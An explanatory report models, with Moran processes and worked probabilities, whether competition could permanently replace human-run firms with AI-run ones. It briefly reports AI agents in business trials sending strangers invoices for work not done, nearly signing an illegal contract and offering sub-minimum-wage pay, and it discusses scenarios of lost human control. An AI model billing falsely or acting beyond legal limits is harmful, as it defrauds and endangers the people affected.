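# Absorbing states and re-entry costs in finite-population models of human-run and AI-run firms

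## What an absorbing state is, and why it matters for human-run firms

An absorbing state is a state that a random process cannot leave once it enters. Biologists use this concept from probability theory to study how one type of organism takes over a small population while another dies out, and the same mathematics works for firms competing for a place in an industry. Applied to firms, it gives a testable form to the argument in the literature on AI risk that competition could replace human-run firms with AI-run ones, and that nobody could then bring the human-run firms back.

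In this report, a human-run firm is one in which people make the main business decisions. In an AI-run firm, AI systems make those decisions without asking a person to approve each one. Either kind of firm may employ many people and use a great deal of AI.

### The claim

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that even incremental progress in AI could lead to an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state. In its account, these systems have served people reasonably well because they could not run without people. Once machines do the same work more competitively, the systems no longer depend on people, and those who resist the change lose out to those who don't.

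This mechanism is easiest to see in firms. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and the use of resources. A company that insisted on strict human oversight would then be at a serious disadvantage and might become uncompetitive. Investors would have another reason to prefer its rivals, because anyone can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while human expertise takes years to develop. Labour law and payroll taxes also make it harder and more expensive to employ people, but hardly affect the use of AI.

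The argument also includes a mechanism called anticipatory disinvestment. When firms and individuals expect machines to take over a task, they stop investing in the skill before the machines can do the job. This is probably the most important part of the argument for the question of reversal, because the people who would staff returning human-run firms never get trained.

The paper argues all of this in words. One chart traces wages as automation proceeds, but for firms the main text doesn't specify the number of competitors, the size of the AI advantage, the probability that the last human-run firm disappears, or the cost of a return. Kulveit and colleagues list the location of tipping points as an open research question. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, points out that they share the assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. The equivalent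 assumption in a model of firms would be that the AI advantage never lapses.

The word "effectively" also needs defining. A change can be irreversible because there is no way back, or because the way back is so rare or expensive that hardly anyone takes it. Only the first is an absorbing state, so the claim could be true without one. A model of an industry also tests only the economic step of the argument and leaves out culture and government.

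### The Moran process

The statistician Patrick Moran proposed the standard model in 1958, for genetics. The population has a fixed size, and each member has a fitness, a number that sets how likely it is to be the one copied. *Moran Process*, an online textbook chapter, gives the algorithm for any number of types. With two types of firm, one replacement goes like this:

1. Give every human-run firm a fitness of 1 and every AI-run firm a fitness of r.
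2. Pick one firm to copy, with a probability proportional to its fitness.
3. Pick one firm to give way, with the same probability for every firm.
4. Put a new firm of the copied type in the empty place, and start again.

The number r is the relative fitness of AI-run firms. If r is 1.5, a given AI-run firm is 1.5 times as likely as a given human-run firm to be copied. "Copying" covers two events in a real industry. A firm may close and be replaced by an entrant modeled on a successful firm, or an existing firm may switch to the other way of running things by imitation. Fitness enters only at step 2, so in this version a weak firm is copied less often than a strong one but is no more likely to close.

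The rule has an obvious weakness as a description of business, because the Moran process has no decision step. *The Cooperation Ceiling* (2026) traces this to the model's origin in biology, where offspring cannot choose their parents. Owners and managers do choose, and some of them look ahead. For firms, the process is best read as a summary of which ones spread and which disappear, with the reasoning of boards and investors included in r.

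### One replacement among four firms

With three human-run firms, one AI-run firm and r = 1.5, total fitness is 3 + 1.5 = 4.5. The firm that is copied is therefore AI-run with probability 1.5/4.5, or 1/3, and human-run with probability 2/3. The firm that is replaced is human-run with probability 3/4 and AI-run with probability 1/4.

The number of AI-run firms rises to two if the copy is AI-run and the firm giving way is human-run: 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. It falls to zero if the copy is human-run and the AI-run firm gives way: 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6. In the remaining 7/12 of cases a firm gives way to another of its own type and the count stays the same. The same arithmetic for every possible mix gives:

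| AI-run firms (of 4) | Chance of one more | Chance of one fewer | Chance of no change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 16.7% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 3 | 20.5% | 13.6% | 65.9% |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

In each of the three middle rows, the chance of a gain is exactly 1.5 times the chance of a loss. A larger AI-run group has more firms that can be copied, but also more that can be replaced. These two effects cancel, so the ratio depends only on r.

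Authors differ on whether the firm that is copied can also be the one replaced. The textbook version allows this, but in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process* (2025) the copy always displaces another individual. With one AI-run firm among four, that rule would change the chances of a gain and a loss to 1/3 and 2/9. Their ratio is still 1.5, so the choice of rule affects the speed of change but not the odds.

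### Why the two ends are absorbing

The top and bottom rows of the table are the absorbing states. When all four firms are AI-run, step 2 can only pick an AI-run firm, so every newcomer is AI-run too. An all-human industry stays all-human for the same reason. Every mixed state is temporary, because some sequence of random replacements leads from it to an absorbing state, and given enough time such a sequence will occur. Extinction is the loss of the last firm of one type, and fixation is the takeover of the whole population by the other, so with two types they are the same event.

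Both end states are permanent because new firms only copy existing ones, regardless of the quality of AI-run firms. In the top row, an AI-run firm would have a 50% advantage, but the industry stays human-run forever because there is no AI-run firm to copy. A model with this rule cannot serve as evidence that replacement is irreversible, because its builder assumed the irreversibility.

Biologists relax the rule by adding mutation, a small chance that a newcomer differs from the individual it copies. The counterpart for firms is the re-entry rate, μ, which is the chance per replacement that a new firm is human-run when no human-run firm is left to copy. Someone might found one from memory, out of conviction, or to fill a gap in the market. In the bottom row of the table, the chance of one fewer AI-run firm is then μ, and the chance of no change is 1 − μ. The all-AI state is no longer absorbing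 for any μ above zero, because the probability that no human-run firm has appeared after t replacements is (1 − μ)^t, which shrinks towards zero as t grows.

That may not help much. With μ at 0.001, the first new human-run firm takes an average of 1,000 replacements to appear. At two replacements a year in the industry, that would take 500 years, and the new firm would then be the only human-run firm among fitter rivals.

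Considerable lock-in can survive without absorbing states. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), individual workers imitate one another in choosing between AI-assisted and unaided work, and the skills of those who rely on AI decay. Occasional spontaneous switching removes the absorbing states. In the simplest version of the model, most people work unaided until the benefit of AI reaches about 0.93, on a scale where fully skilled unaided work is worth 1. Most then switch to AI, and the benefit has to fall to about 0.33 before most switch back. The gap is much narrower, roughly 0.96 against 0.79, in a version that tracks each person's skill and lets skills adapt quickly, because those who kept working unaided stay good at it. The difficulty of return therefore depends heavily on what happens to skills, and we can infer very little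 about it from the absence of an absorbing state alone.

### Three quantities to calculate

The claim about firms can be broken into quantities that a model can calculate. The first is the extinction probability, the chance that human-run firms die out. Without re-entry, it equals the fixation probability of AI-run firms, the chance that they take over from a given starting number, usually one. When neither type has an advantage, a single AI-run firm among N firms takes over with probability 1/N. A formula in r gives the probability in other cases.

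The fixation time is the average number of replacements until takeover, counting only the runs in which takeover happens. *Dynamics of fluctuating populations in multi-state switching environments* (2026), a study of competing cell types, instead uses the unconditional mean, which averages over both endings. That average would be misleading for human-run firms because it includes all the runs in which the first AI-run firm fails almost at once.

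The last quantity, the re-entry cost, is what someone must spend to found a viable human-run firm after the type has died out, including what they spend to rebuild lost skills. It has no counterpart in genetics, where mutations occur without anyone paying for them. The higher the re-entry cost, the lower μ is likely to be.

Lost skills could in principle push μ all the way to zero. *The enrichment paradox* (2026) reaches that kind of conclusion with an equation for human capability H, which runs from 0 to 1, when people delegate a share D of their tasks to AI:

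dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first term is learning by practice, at rate α, and the second is forgetting, at rate β. The paper concludes that once H is close to zero, even taking the AI away restores nothing, because no skill remains to relearn from. But the equation also contains a small constant, ε. If ε is exactly zero, the conclusion holds at H = 0, which is then an absorbing state for skill. If ε is positive and people take back all their tasks (D = 0), capability grows from zero at the rate αε, so recovery is possible, though it may be very slow. This constant plays the same role for skills as μ does for firms, and whether either is zero or just small is an empirical question.

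### From genes to games

In the simplest genetic version, fitness is constant. In 2004 Martin Nowak and co-authors applied the process to game theory by letting fitness depend on the payoffs each type earns against the rest of the population, so a type's fitness changes as that type becomes rarer or more common. This matters for firms because an AI-run firm may well earn more once its suppliers and customers are AI-run too.

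In a small example from the textbook chapter, four students choose between citing a textbook and citing a new preprint, and they gain from citing the same thing as their neighbours. One student who starts with the preprint converts the whole group with probability 2/9, slightly less than the 1/4 that pure chance would give. But when only one student still cites the textbook, that student's payoff is zero and nobody copies them, so the last of a type can do far worse than one of a few.

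### An industry of 20 firms

An industry of four firms is too small to illustrate more than the arithmetic, so the following examples use an invented industry of 20. AI-run firms have a relative fitness of either 1.1, a slight advantage, or 1.5, a large one. The re-entry rate is 0.001 unless stated otherwise. All figures for this industry are illustrations calculated from the formulas, not forecasts for any real market.

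Suppose that 19 firms are human-run and one is AI-run. With r at 1.1, the next replacement has a 5.2% chance of adding a second AI-run firm, a 4.7% chance of removing the only one, and a 90.1% chance of changing nothing. With r at 1.5, the figures are 7.0%, 4.6% and 88.4%. Among replacements that change the number of AI-run firms, 52% increase it in the first case and 60% in the second. Even with a 50% advantage, then, the first AI-run firm has a 40% chance of being eliminated at the first change. A model with infinitely many firms leaves out this risk, as does any argument that infers a takeover from greater competitiveness alone.

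### What others have modelled so far

Economists have begun to simulate automated economies, but mostly without this kind of competition. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tracks money flows between households, a firm, the government and the rest of the world. Its baseline has a single representative firm, which pays a markup for AI as an input. Wossnig calls competition between separate AI-native and human-incumbent firms the "most consequential remaining structural extension". An AI-native producer captures the entire output of the firms it displaces, which is much more than the markup an AI supplier collects.

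Nobody appears to have filled that gap with a finite-population model since Wossnig's paper came out in June 2026. Five searches of the preprint server arXiv, up to early December 2026, found no model in which a limited number of human-run and AI-run firms replace one another at random. The searches did not cover the wider web, news or forums, so such a model may exist elsewhere.

Existing work covers the parts separately. On firms, *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026) comes closest, with a model in which human-only, mixed and AI-only firms compete in the same markets. In one of its examples, the AI's task skills stay fixed while its ability to coordinate with other agents rises. At a coordination level of about 0.85, AI-only production becomes cheaper, the human-only firms disappear, and employment of human specialists drops from twelve to zero in one step. This equilibrium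 model finds the industry's best arrangement at each level of capability. Because it has no randomness, and founding a firm in the example costs nothing beyond wages and computing, it can show at what point human-only firms disappear but not how hard it would be for them to return.

Other models that include firms were built for different questions. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm chooses how much of its own workforce to automate, so the change happens inside surviving firms. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) models selection among organisations that contain both people and AI agents. It uses the Price equation, which splits a change in average performance into parts due to selection between groups and within them. Because the equation describes averages, it does not track the number of human-run firms down to the last one.

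In the models with random replacement, no human-run firms can die out. *Evolution of fairness in hybrid populations with specialised AI agents* (2026) puts people and AI agents in one finite population but fixes the number of each, so neither group can disappear. The closest match, Chassang's *Interactive Alignment* (2026), applies a Moran process with mutation to a population of farms, all run by AI agents. Some farms share their output with humans and refuse to trade with farms of a different type, while selfish farms keep everything and expand faster. As in any Moran process, the two single-type populations are absorbing only without mutation.

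Mutation can always bring the sharing farms back, but it hardly helps them. By Chassang's formula for very rare mutations, in a population of 20 farms, those that give away half their output would make up about two millionths of the population on average in the long run. This assumes equal mutation rates in both directions, which Chassang considers optimistic because there are many more ways to weaken a principle than to rediscover it. The model also has no re-entry cost, since a lost principle returns whenever an AI agent happens to mutate. To re-enter, a human-run firm would need capital, customers and people who still know the trade.

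## Choosing the firms, the strategies and the rule of replacement

A Moran process needs a fixed list of members, a label for each one and a rule for how one replaces another. Real industries don't come with these, so the modeller has to choose them. A careless choice can make human-run firms go extinct in the model while people still run much of the industry.

### Firms, product lines or decisions

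The obvious unit to count is the firm, because firms open, close and copy one another. But firms often hand activities over to AI one at a time. A retailer might let AI set its prices while people still pick suppliers and hire staff. A modeller could therefore count product lines instead, or decision rights (the authority to make one kind of decision).

It can be hard to say whether even a single shop is AI-run. Luna, an AI agent, manages Andon Market, a San Francisco shop that the startup Andon Labs opened in April 2026 (Barmann, 2026, *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*). In August, Luna recommended dismissing an employee, and people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*). Whether the shop counts as AI-run therefore depends on whether dismissing staff is a main decision.

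The number of human-run firms depends heavily on the cut-off used to define them. Suppose each firm in the 20-firm industry makes five main decisions: prices, products, suppliers, hiring and investment. A modeller calls a firm human-run if people make at least three of them. At first people make all 100 decisions. Some years later, people make only the hiring and investment decisions at 12 firms, and AI makes all five at the other eight. The number of human-run firms is now zero, and in a model without re-entry it stays at zero, although people still make 24 of the 100 decisions. If one decision in five were enough to count as human-run, the same industry would have 12 human-run firms.

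Adding a third type, the mixed firm, removes most of this problem. The model can then distinguish an industry where mixed firms have replaced human-run firms from one where every firm is AI-run. Returning to human control is probably also cheaper from a mixed firm, which can hand decisions back one at a time to people it already employs. A fully graded model gives each firm a number, such as the share of decisions that people make, so the modeller has to say how low the average must fall before human control counts as lost.

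Smaller units also enlarge the population. If each decision right is a member, the industry has 100 members, and a single AI-run member with no advantage takes over with probability 1/100 instead of 1/20. This assumes that firms copy each decision separately, which is doubtful when pricing depends on purchasing. The 20-firm model counts whole firms of two types, because the re-entry cost is the cost of founding a firm. Under this count, extinction comes earlier than it would in a graded model.

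### Which firms belong in the population

N should be the number of firms that can take one another's place, but firms can copy others that they don't compete with. Suppose 20 bakeries are spread across five towns, four in each. They compete for customers only within their town, which suggests an N of 4. But a founder can copy a bakery from the next town, so the type isn't extinct when one town loses its last human-run bakery. An N of 4 would therefore make that loss look too permanent, while an N of 20 would treat bakeries in different towns as direct competitors. One remedy is to model each town separately and allow occasional copying between them.

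The Moran process also fixes N, so every exit makes room for exactly one entrant. *Innovation and Imitation* (Benhabib, Brunet and Hager, 2020) compares two versions of a model in which a finite group of firms innovate and copy one another. In the first, the number of firms is fixed and the productivity gap between leaders and laggards fluctuates. In the second, a firm exits if it falls more than a set distance behind the leaders, so the number of firms fluctuates. In an industry like the second, the last five human-run firms could close without any AI-run firm replacing them.

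If AI-run firms cost very little to start, hundreds might open without a single human-run firm closing. Human-run firms would become a tiny share of the industry, but founders could still copy them. So a forecast that AI-run firms will soon be the great majority does not imply that human-run firms will go extinct. A count of firms also doesn't measure their size, since a human-run firm with half the industry's sales counts the same as a one-person shop.

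### Exit, imitation and deliberate choice

A type can spread because firms close and founders copy the survivors, because existing firms imitate their rivals, or because managers work out what would suit their own firm. These routes differ in speed and in whether anyone can refuse the change. *The Cooperation Ceiling* compares the Moran process, which does not allow refusal, with three rules that do.

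Under Fermi imitation, a firm compares itself with one randomly chosen rival and switches to the rival's type with probability

1 / (1 + e^(β × (own profit − rival's profit)))

where β measures how strongly it reacts to the difference. Under aspiration dynamics, a firm tends to switch when its profit falls short of a target. Under introspection dynamics, it uses the same formula as Fermi imitation but replaces the rival's profit with the profit it would itself earn after switching.

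Whose profit a firm considers matters more than whether it is free to refuse a switch. Take a human-run law firm that earns 10 million a year, while an AI-run rival earns 12 million. The firm's clients pay for personal attention, so it would earn only 6 million if it became AI-run. With β at 1 per million, the firm has an 88% chance of switching under Fermi imitation, which lets it refuse but compares its profit with the rival's, and a 1.8% chance under introspection, which compares its profit with what it would earn after switching. *The Cooperation Ceiling* therefore mainly distinguishes extrinsic rules, which depend on other members' payoffs, from intrinsic rules, which depend on the member's own. The Moran process and Fermi imitation are both extrinsic.

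The paper also proves a limit on two extrinsic rules, the Moran process and Fermi imitation. If every free-rider in a mixed population earns more than every cooperator, and random switching is equally likely in both directions, cooperators make up at most half of the population on average in the long run. This holds even when each player would gain by cooperating. In the paper's example, players pay into a pot that is multiplied and shared equally. If the multiple exceeds the number of players, everyone gets back more than they pay in, but free-riders still earn more than cooperators, so others copy them. Cooperation did not exceed half in any of the 56,000 parameter combinations tested for the two extrinsic rules. Under introspection, it exceeded half in 90% of the combinations where the multiple was larger than the number of players.

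If the players are firms, an industry could settle on AI-run firms even though every owner would earn more with a human-run one. This would happen if AI-run firms always out-earned the human-run firms beside them. The theorem doesn't apply exactly to the 20-firm industry, where re-entry works in one direction and only after extinction. But a modeller's choice of an imitation rule clearly helps determine the result.

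The rule also determines whether extinction is absorbing. Aspiration and introspection have no absorbing states even without mutation, because a manager in an all-AI industry can consider switching to a human-run firm without having one to copy. With β again at 1, a firm that would lose 4 million a year by switching back would still switch in 1.8% of its reviews. The first human-run firm would then reappear after 56 reviews on average, compared with 1,000 replacements at a re-entry rate of 0.001. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that managers know what a human-run firm would earn and can find people to run it. It is also unclear who would carry out the review in an AI-run firm, since the owners might do it or might have left it to the AI.

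Exit and entry probably best describes trades in which firms rarely change how they are run and investors fund copies of whatever worked. Introspection suits large companies with boards and strategy departments. The 20-firm industry uses the Moran rule, partly because exact formulas exist for it.

### Why relative profit can matter more than profit

Fitness is harder to define than it seems, because the firms that maximise profit are not always the most likely to survive. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm with market power can give up some profit in a way that costs its rivals even more. It is then less likely to survive than before, but more likely to survive than they are. Schaffer calls such behaviour spiteful. When firms have market power, therefore, Milton Friedman's well-known argument that profit maximisation sums up what a firm needs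 to survive is not generally true.

A small invented case shows how this works. Two firms, A and B, have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2 × (its own price) + (its rival's price) units. If both charge 4, each sells 8 units and earns 32, and neither can earn more by changing its price alone. The other rows show what happens when A, and then B, charges less:

| A's price | B's price | A's profit | B's profit |
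|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 32 | 32 |
| 3 | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| 3 | 3 | 27 | 27 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 29.25 | 28.13 |

When A cuts its price to 3, its profit falls by 2 and B's falls by 4. If investors copy whichever firm does better, they copy A, and the industry ends up in the third row, where both firms earn less than before the cut. A profit-maximiser facing a rival that charges 3 would charge 3.75 (last row). This raises its profit from 27 to 28.13, but the rival earns 29.25, so investors still copy the rival and the industry stays in the third row.

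The effect fades quickly as N grows. Suppose 20 firms face the same demand, with the average price of the other 19 in place of the single rival's price. A firm that cuts its price from 4 to 3 earns 30, while its rivals each earn 31.8, because the damage is spread over all of them. It would earn more than its rivals only if it cut its price by less than about 0.11, and then the difference would be negligible. Spite is therefore a concern in towns with two or three bakeries but hardly matters in a single market of 20 equal firms. Where spite affects pricing, AI-run firms could have an r above 1 without being more productive, because they are more willing to price this way.

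A modeller must still convert profit into fitness. *The Cooperation Ceiling* uses the formula 1 − ε + ε × payoff, where ε, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much the payoff counts. With the profits of 30 and 28 from the second row, A's relative fitness is 1.07 if ε is 1, 1.05 if ε is 0.1 and 1.02 if ε is 0.01. The profit gap behind an r of 1.5 therefore depends on how closely investors and imitators follow profits, and it is 50% only if ε is 1.

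### Selection in a simulated market

In October 2026 an experiment showed selection of this kind acting on AI agents. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, gave 20 copies of one language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the same arithmetic problem with five-digit numbers in each of 25 rounds. The agents differed only in their system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer.

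One version of the market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. The other didn't penalise errors but charged one unit for each token, a fragment of text that the model produces. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. A new agent replaced it, using a reworded copy of the prompt from one of the five most profitable survivors. In a neutral control, the researchers removed two agents at random each round and copied others at random, so prompts could vary but success didn't affect which ones spread. They ran each condition ten times.

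| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding prompts with descendants at the end (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 |

Answers in the control became longer and more accurate, but these changes were not statistically significant, so rewording alone may push prompts in that direction. Compared with the control, both changes in the token market and the gain in accuracy under fines can be attributed to selection, but the rise in token use under fines can't.

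Accuracy collapsed even though nothing in the token market rewarded wrong answers. The model gets more sums right when it writes out its working, so selection for short answers also selected for wrong ones. No agent planned this, since none knew the rules or received feedback. If customers pay without checking the work, the same process could favour AI-run firms that are cheap but do poor work.

The token market also shows how fast a small population can narrow to a single lineage. It had about two replacements a round, or 50 in a run, and in eight of the ten runs every surviving agent descended from one founder. This never happened in the control, which had just as many replacements. The five best agents were the ones to copy whether or not they made money, and at 160 tokens an answer the average agent was still losing 60 units in the last round.

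This is good evidence that bankruptcy and copying are enough to produce selection among AI agents. It gives no estimate of r, because there were no human-run competitors and the agents did not trade with one another. The researchers also wrote the rule of replacement themselves.

### Trials with real money

AI agents that run actual businesses have mostly lost money. In the largest recent trial, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three leading models each started five online businesses. Each business had $1,000, a bank account and 77 hours from 30 November 2026, and people were not allowed to help, according to Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*. All 15 lost money:

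| Model | Sales by its five businesses | Average result per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | −$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | −$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | −$256 |

新智元's Chinese news report *AI开15家真公司77小时12单无一盈利* (2026) notes that the 12 sales brought in $698. GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little, after concluding that doing nothing would be most profitable. A replacement rule that copies the top-ranked firm would fill an industry with firms that sell nothing. Over a year, a rule based on staying in business would probably favour a different type, so which type looks fitter can depend on how long the modeller measures profit.

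Other trials look no better. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven models that each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned no revenue and cost their operators nearly $3,200, mostly in fees for running the models. They also sent strangers $12,431 in invoices, nearly all from one model billing for work it had not done, and the organisers immediately voided them. Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (2026) reported in November that the café gets fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that running the AI agent often costs as much as the day's revenue or more. Andon Market had no customers and was losing money fast when a reporter visited, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

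Simulated businesses do much better. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, where models run an imaginary vending machine business for a year, the leading model finished with an average of about $15,500. A modeller who took r from simulations like this would probably set it too high for real markets.

The most encouraging real-world results come from Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), in which Claude models ran small shops in the company's offices. The first version lost money. In the second phase, newer models had better tools and had to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but the models still made serious mistakes. The shopkeeper and its AI "CEO" were ready to sign an onion contract that US law forbids until an employee stepped in, and the shopkeeper offered someone a security job at less than the minimum wage. The shopkeeper also had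 no means of paying, so a person was involved in every purchase, which makes the shop a mixed firm by a strict definition.

Anthropic says that the agents still needed "a great deal of human support", from stacking shelves to getting them out of trouble with customers. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna, at Andon Market, had forgotten its own attendance policy by the time it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. A fair estimate of r would charge AI-run firms for the people who catch such mistakes.

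The value of r may well be below 1 at present, at least for small shops and online start-ups, but these trials don't establish this. None included human founders with the same money and time, and plenty of new human-run businesses also lose money in their first three days. Selection also barely acts on the businesses in these trials. Andon Market stays open because its owner learns from it or, in Barmann's less charitable view, because it is good marketing. Project Vend improved because engineers upgraded the same shop, whereas a firm in a Moran process changes only when a copy replaces it. If such upgrades continue, r will rise over time, so a constant r of 1.1 or 1.5 is a simplification.

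### When AI-run firms fail together

The Moran process replaces one firm at a time, and a firm's chance of being replaced doesn't depend on which AI system it uses. Real AI-run firms are likely to share systems. Andon Labs' 15 businesses, for example, ran on three models. Firms that share a system can also share its weaknesses. In Project Vend, the AI "CEO" was supposed to correct the shopkeeper's errors but had many of the same blind spots. Anthropic attributes this to both using the same underlying model.

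AI-run firms are much more likely to all fail at once if they depend on the same system. Suppose that 15 of the 20 firms are AI-run and that each has a 1% chance of failing in any month. If they fail independently, the chance that all 15 fail in the same month is 1 in 10^30. If they all depend on one system that fails with probability 1%, the chance is 1 in 100. The average number of failures per month is the same in both cases.

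Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model such shared failures. In a normal period, each copy of an AI system earns resources that are used to make more copies. With probability p, a shock hits every copy in the family at once, and the family's future then depends on how many copies people or the system itself restore. A copy can use a fraction c of its resources to serve people. This slows its growth in normal periods, but improves its chance of being restored after a shock if people prefer to restore the copies that served them.

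Growth compounds, so one disastrous period can cancel the gains of many good ones. The families that grow most in the long run therefore mix the two behaviours as insurance. If people always recognise the helpful copies and the AI can't restore itself, the best share of helpful behaviour is p/c, capped at 1. With p at 5% and c at 10%, the best share is a half. The incentive to help disappears once the AI can restore itself well enough. With p at 2% and c at 10%, that happens when its capacity to do so reaches about a fifth of the human capacity.

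An appendix applies the same logic to people, and it is the part most relevant to human-run firms. People can either pay to stay able to work without AI or rely on it and lose everything when it fails. Selection favours a share of independence equal to the probability of failure divided by the cost of independence. This applies roughly to the 20-firm industry if human-run firms count as independent and the cost is 1 − 1/r, which is 9% when r is 1.1 and 33% when r is 1.5. If AI fails in 1% of periods, the favoured share of human-run firms is 11%, or about two firms, when r is 1.1, and 3%, or less than one firm, when r is 1.5.

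It doesn't follow that two human-run firms would survive. Lo and Zhao's share applies to a single lineage that keeps a mixture, like an owner who runs one shop in nine without AI. The Moran process does not maintain such a mixture, and the human-run firms may be gone before the first failure. The insurance also fails if every member of a lineage acts the same way. Lo and Zhao show that selection then favours all of one behaviour or all of the other, as it would for an owner who runs every shop the same way.

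Shared failure can save human-run firms if it happens before they go extinct. If all 15 AI-run firms depend on one system and it fails permanently, the only firms left to copy are the five human-run ones, and they take over the industry in a single event. If the 15 are spread evenly over three systems and one fails, five human-run and ten AI-run firms remain. With r at 1.5, a human-run firm then fills the first empty place with probability 5/(5 + 1.5 × 10), or 25%.

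Once the human-run firms are extinct, the same failure leaves no firm of either type to copy. The Moran process has no rule for what happens next, so the modeller must add one. Little changes if the AI-run firms return from backups within days, but if people have to rebuild the industry, the re-entry cost becomes decisive.

The importance of this depends on p, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that there is no record of comparable failures from which to estimate it. Human-run firms may also be less independent than the calculation assumes, since many will use the same AI systems for accounts, orders or customer service. In the 20-firm industry, firms are still replaced independently, one at a time. If its AI-run firms shared a system that human-run firms could do without, its figures would overstate the chance that human-run firms die out.

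## Calculating the probability that human-run firms die out

After choosing the number of firms and the replacement rule, the modeller can use the odds of a single replacement to calculate the probability that human-run firms die out.

### From one replacement to a takeover

Let φ(i) be the fixation probability of AI-run firms, and so the extinction probability of human-run firms, in an industry that now has i AI-run firms. The next replacement adds one AI-run firm with probability "gain", removes one with probability "loss", and otherwise changes nothing. The chance of takeover today must equal the average of the chances after that replacement:

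φ(i) = gain × φ(i + 1) + loss × φ(i − 1) + (1 − gain − loss) × φ(i)

Altrock and Traulsen (2009), in *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations*, start from the same balance equation. The cases with no change cancel out, which leaves

φ(i + 1) − φ(i) = (loss / gain) × (φ(i) − φ(i − 1))

Each additional AI-run firm therefore increases the chance of takeover by the previous firm's increase multiplied by loss/gain. With constant fitness, loss/gain is 1/r for every mix of firms, so if the first AI-run firm adds x, the second adds x/r, the third x/r², and so on. The N increases sum to 1 because takeover is certain once all N firms are AI-run.

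In the four-firm industry with r = 1.5, the first AI-run firm raises the probability of an AI takeover by x, and the second, third and fourth raise it by a further 0.667x, 0.444x and 0.296x. These increases sum to 2.407x, which must equal 1 because the takeover is complete when all four firms are AI-run, so x is 0.415. The probability of takeover is therefore 41.5% starting with one AI-run firm, 69.2% with two and 87.7% with three.

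For any N, the sum is a geometric series, and it gives

φ(i) = (1 − r^−i) / (1 − r^−N)

The numerator, 1 − r^−i, is the probability that AI-run firms would never die out if r were above 1 and their number could grow without limit. In that case, the descendants of one AI-run firm would all eventually disappear with probability 1/r, and those of i firms with probability r^−i.

A real industry has room for only N firms, and the contest ends when AI-run firms reach that number. The numerator omits runs in which they would have reached N and later died out, which should count. Dividing by 1 − r^−N, the chance that a group of N would never die out, puts those runs back. The formula also holds when r is below 1, although this interpretation doesn't. When r is 1, the formula gives 0/0, and the chance that AI-run firms reach N is i/N.

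### Results for the 20-firm industry

| AI-run firms at the start (of 20) | r = 1 | r = 1.1 | r = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10.7% | 33.3% |
| 2 | 10% | 20.4% | 55.6% |
| 5 | 25% | 44.5% | 86.9% |
| 10 | 50% | 72.2% | 98.3% |
| 15 | 75% | 89.3% | 99.8% |
| 19 | 95% | 98.25% | 99.985% |

Starting from one AI-run firm, a 10% advantage doubles the chance that AI-run firms replace all human-run firms, but they still die out about nine times in ten. Even with a 50% advantage, they die out two times in three. The advantage only changes the odds of each step, and when only one AI-run firm exists, a single bad step can eliminate the type.

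The less fit type sometimes wins. If the industry starts evenly split and r is 1.1, human-run firms take over in 28% of runs, even though the odds are against them at every step. A single industry in which people kept control would therefore be weak evidence that AI-run firms had no advantage there. The last row is for a lone human-run firm among 19 AI-run ones. Its probability of taking over is 1.75% when r is 1.1 and 0.015% when r is 1.5. These probabilities matter once human-run firms can re-enter after extinction.

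Founders can try again after a failure, so the high failure rate in the first row is little reassurance. With r at 1.1, seven attempts, each made after the last has failed, give a 55% chance that one leads to a takeover. With r at 1.5, two attempts give a 56% chance. The early losses of AI-run shops and online start-ups don't rule out a later takeover, even if r never rises.

### When fitness depends on the mix

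If a firm's fitness depends on how common its type is, the ratio of loss to gain changes with the mix, and the constant-fitness formula no longer applies. Antal and Scheuring, in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations*, give a general version. Write f(j) for the fitness of an AI-run firm when there are j of them, and g(j) for the fitness of a human-run firm at the same mix. Then set q(0) = 1 and

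q(k) = g(1)/f(1) × g(2)/f(2) × … × g(k)/f(k)

φ(i) = [q(0) + … + q(i − 1)] / [q(0) + … + q(N − 1)]

This is the same sum of shrinking or growing amounts as before. With constant fitness, q(k) is r^−k and the earlier formula returns.

For an example, suppose that every firm in the 20-firm industry deals equally with the other 19, and that its fitness is its average payoff. These payoffs are invented:

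| | From an AI-run partner | From a human-run partner |
|---|---|---|
| AI-run firm earns | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Human-run firm earns | 0.9 | 1.0 |

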